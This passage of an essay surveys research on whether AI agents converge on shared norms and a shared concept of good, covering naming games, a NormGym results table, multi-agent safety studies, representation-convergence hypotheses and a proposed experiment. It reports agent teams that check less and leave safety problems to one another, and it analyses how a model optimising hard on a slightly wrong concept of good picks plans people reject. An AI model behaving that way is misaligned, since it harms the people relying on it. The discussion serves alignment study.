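Agents' training on human text is less of a problem when that text could not have supplied the norm they adopt. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had populations of language-model agents play a naming game. Agents met in random pairs, each picked a name from a list, and both scored if the names matched. Although each agent remembered only its own recent meetings, the whole population came to accept one name. Populations also came to favour certain names even when individual agents had initially shown no preference, and a committed minority could sometimes overturn an established name. These results support the prediction that agents will form conventions, but they are weaker evidence about morality, because no agent in a naming game gains by breaking the convention.

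In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the norms are both arbitrary and inconvenient. A newcomer with errands to do enters a simulated place, such as a café, with six to ten agents in all. The place has a hidden rule, for example that queues must zigzag or that members of one group must use a particular door. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a visible red cross and loses points. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule, then must complete new errands without ever breaking it, although the shortest route always does. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded in the place where the newcomer learned the rule.

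| What the rule governs | Best agent trained from scratch | Claude Opus 5 | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where one may go | 44 | 69 | 100 |
| How or when one may act | 0 | 48 | 100 |
| How to queue with others | 0 | 67 | 88 |
| Who gets which seat or door | 9 | 30 | 67 |
| All rules | 13 | 55 | 88 |

The human column somewhat overstates human performance, because it reports only the best performance on each of 25 rules. The agents trained from scratch did far worse than the language model, despite a million steps of practice with each rule. Learning from human text evidently gave the model a general ability to work out rules, as well as knowledge of familiar ones.

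The models revised their ideas about the rule mainly after breaking it themselves, less after seeing someone else punished, and hardly at all after seeing others behave correctly. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw others come too close 173 times without punishment, but kept this belief until it was penalized itself. Human participants, by contrast, said they learned largely by watching. Once the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose from 44% to 91%, so it could follow norms much better than it could discover them.

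This partly supports the last step of the four-step account, in which a learner discovers what a group expects. But Li and colleagues didn't test whether following the rule became rewarding in itself, and the penalties gave every newcomer a selfish reason to comply.

Even agents with similar values may not cooperate well. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks, largely because each member checked less and left problems to the others. Naming one agent as safety lead helped. In *Worse Together* (also November 2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings with shared resources. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Agents that learned from much the same writing can evidently still have conflicts of interest.

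### Whether learners form the same concepts

Minds could share a concept of good without sharing a motive to do good. The strongest reason to expect shared concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. It holds that some ways of summarising the world are so useful for prediction that very different minds will find the same ones.

The standard example is a gas in a sealed box. Once an observer knows the temperature, measuring molecules in the left corner gives almost no further information about those in the right corner. The observer can also work out the temperature from either corner alone. Wentworth's mathematics shows that a summary with both properties, such as temperature, can be translated between observers who model the world differently. An alien physicist would therefore probably have a concept that we could translate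 as "temperature".

Kindness is a less obvious candidate for a natural abstraction than temperature. Wentworth claims that the things people value, such as trees and friends, can be described in terms of natural abstractions, but not that human values as a whole are natural abstractions. He thinks niceness and cooperation are better candidates than human values in general, but accepts that the human versions may be natural only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

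In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that neural networks are all approaching the same picture of reality, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Inside a network, each concept corresponds to a point in a space with many dimensions, and related concepts tend to be close together. The researchers compared the patterns of distances between these points in different networks. The patterns seemed to grow more alike as the networks became more capable, even between networks trained on text and networks trained on images.

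Part of this growing likeness came from the way researchers measured it, according to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from the Swiss university where some of the critics work. In spaces with many dimensions, unrelated points all end up at nearly the same distance from one another. If each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve, the typical variation in the squared distance between two points, as a fraction of its average, is

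√(2/d)

where d is the number of dimensions. This is about 82% in three dimensions and 1.4% in 10,000. Two large networks can therefore look similar even if nobody has trained either of them. When the critics corrected for this, the evidence that whole networks were converging on one picture largely disappeared.

Agreement about which concepts are neighbours survived. Take the ten concepts closest to "dog", out of a hundred others, in each of two networks. Unrelated lists would share one concept on average, so an overlap of seven would be unlikely to arise by chance. The critics found this local agreement across language, image and video models, and named their alternative the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relationships and categories.

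Local agreement might be enough for a shared concept of fairness, if every mind placed fairness near promises and far from theft. But the networks in these studies learned from human sentences and from pictures that people had chosen to take. A picture of a birthday party, for example, shows a lot about what matters to people. The problem of shared text therefore applies to shared concepts too, though probably less to "edge" or "solid object" than to "fair".

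### A concept of good that holds only in familiar cases

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 essay that Jan Kulveit appears to have written, offers a more modest view. It compares concepts to body shapes. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs came to look alike because they all had to move fast through water. But they also all inherited a spine, which evolved only once, and squid, which have no spine, look quite different. In the same way, learners that face similar data and pressures should form similar concepts, but this may depend on some other feature they happen to share.

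Every mind has limited memory and computation, so any learner gains by compressing what it knows. An exact description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but describing it as one object with a position and a speed takes only a few. Kulveit expects aliens to have concepts of objects, causes and arithmetic, and, if they live at about our scale, of containers and obstacles. He expects them to share our concepts of promises and money only if they study us.

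An image classifier can agree with people about ordinary photographs without sharing their concepts. A standard classifier and a person will both call a photograph of an apple an apple. But someone can deliberately alter the photograph so slightly that people barely notice, and the classifier will confidently call it a toaster. Researchers led by Stanislav Fort made classifiers much harder to fool by having them look at each image at several resolutions and give consistent answers. To make one of these classifiers see an elephant as a dinosaur, an attacker had to colour the elephant green and give it spikes, which would make it look more like a dinosaur to people too. So a machine could learn the human concept, but only with the right design.

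Kulveit applies this to a learned concept of good. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a language model released in 2024, learned a general and perhaps natural concept of goodness. A natural concept should stay reliable when a more powerful system depends on it, while one that is only convergent may match ours in familiar cases but fail when a system searches hard for whatever scores highest. Goal misgeneralisation involves a similar hidden gap between what a system learned and what its designers intended.

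A simple calculation shows why searching harder matters. Suppose an AI's concept of good matches ours except for one plan in a thousand, which it rates far too highly. If it considers n plans and carries out the one it rates best, the chance that it picks a plan people would reject is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a mind agrees with humans on 99.9% of cases, a random set of ten plans has about a 1% chance of including one they disagree on, and a set of 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. That level of agreement might be close enough to convergence for a mind that only gave opinions.

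Readers of the essay disagreed about whether "good" is likely to be a natural concept. One doubted that different kinds of agents would reliably form it. Another thought that intelligent social primates living in large groups of mostly unrelated members might converge on it, but that intelligent insects in colonies of close relatives perhaps would not. A third observed that people have the concepts of complete selfishness and complete selflessness without being completely selfish or selfless. A mind that shared our concept of good exactly could therefore still behave like the confidence trickster, which limits what any result about concepts could prove.

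### The missing experiment

Nobody has trained capable agents among other agents without human data or social reward. The selfish learners that came to cooperate played simple games, and many of their partners followed fixed strategies. Language models are capable enough to be interesting, but they learned from human data.

The experiment would start with agents that have several bodily needs and rewards that don't refer to other agents. They would keep learning throughout their lives, in a world that allows trade, theft, teaching and revenge. Some populations would live where no agent could meet its needs alone, and others where any agent could. The researchers would run each version many times from different random starting points to get independent cases.

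Once the agents' behavior had stabilized, the researchers would test what the agents had learned. They could use the earlier test for distinguishing an end from a means or a habit, with a companion that could no longer help or retaliate. They could also check whether the agents' networks, without any human examples, grouped cheating with theft or separated a broken promise from an accident.

The five views predict different results:

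- On the four-step account, agents in the world of mutual need should go on caring for companions after the benefits end.
- The game-theoretic view predicts cooperation in that world, but allows it to stop once a companion becomes useless.
- Byrnes would expect agents to stop helping such a companion, since no reward in the experiment responds to another agent's welfare.
- Defenders of contingency would expect repeated runs to produce different moralities.
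- The convergence of careful reflection could show up only if the agents became able to examine and discuss their own values.

The main obstacle to testing this with artificial agents is that the most capable ones currently get much of their ability from human writing. In Li and colleagues' test, agents trained from scratch learned hardly any of the rules that involved other people, even with a separate agent for each rule. If such agents failed to form friendships, it might be because they couldn't learn well enough. Researchers would also have to keep their own values out of the world they built. In Köster and colleagues' experiment, coloured marks showed the agents which acts were wrong before any of them had learned to disapprove.
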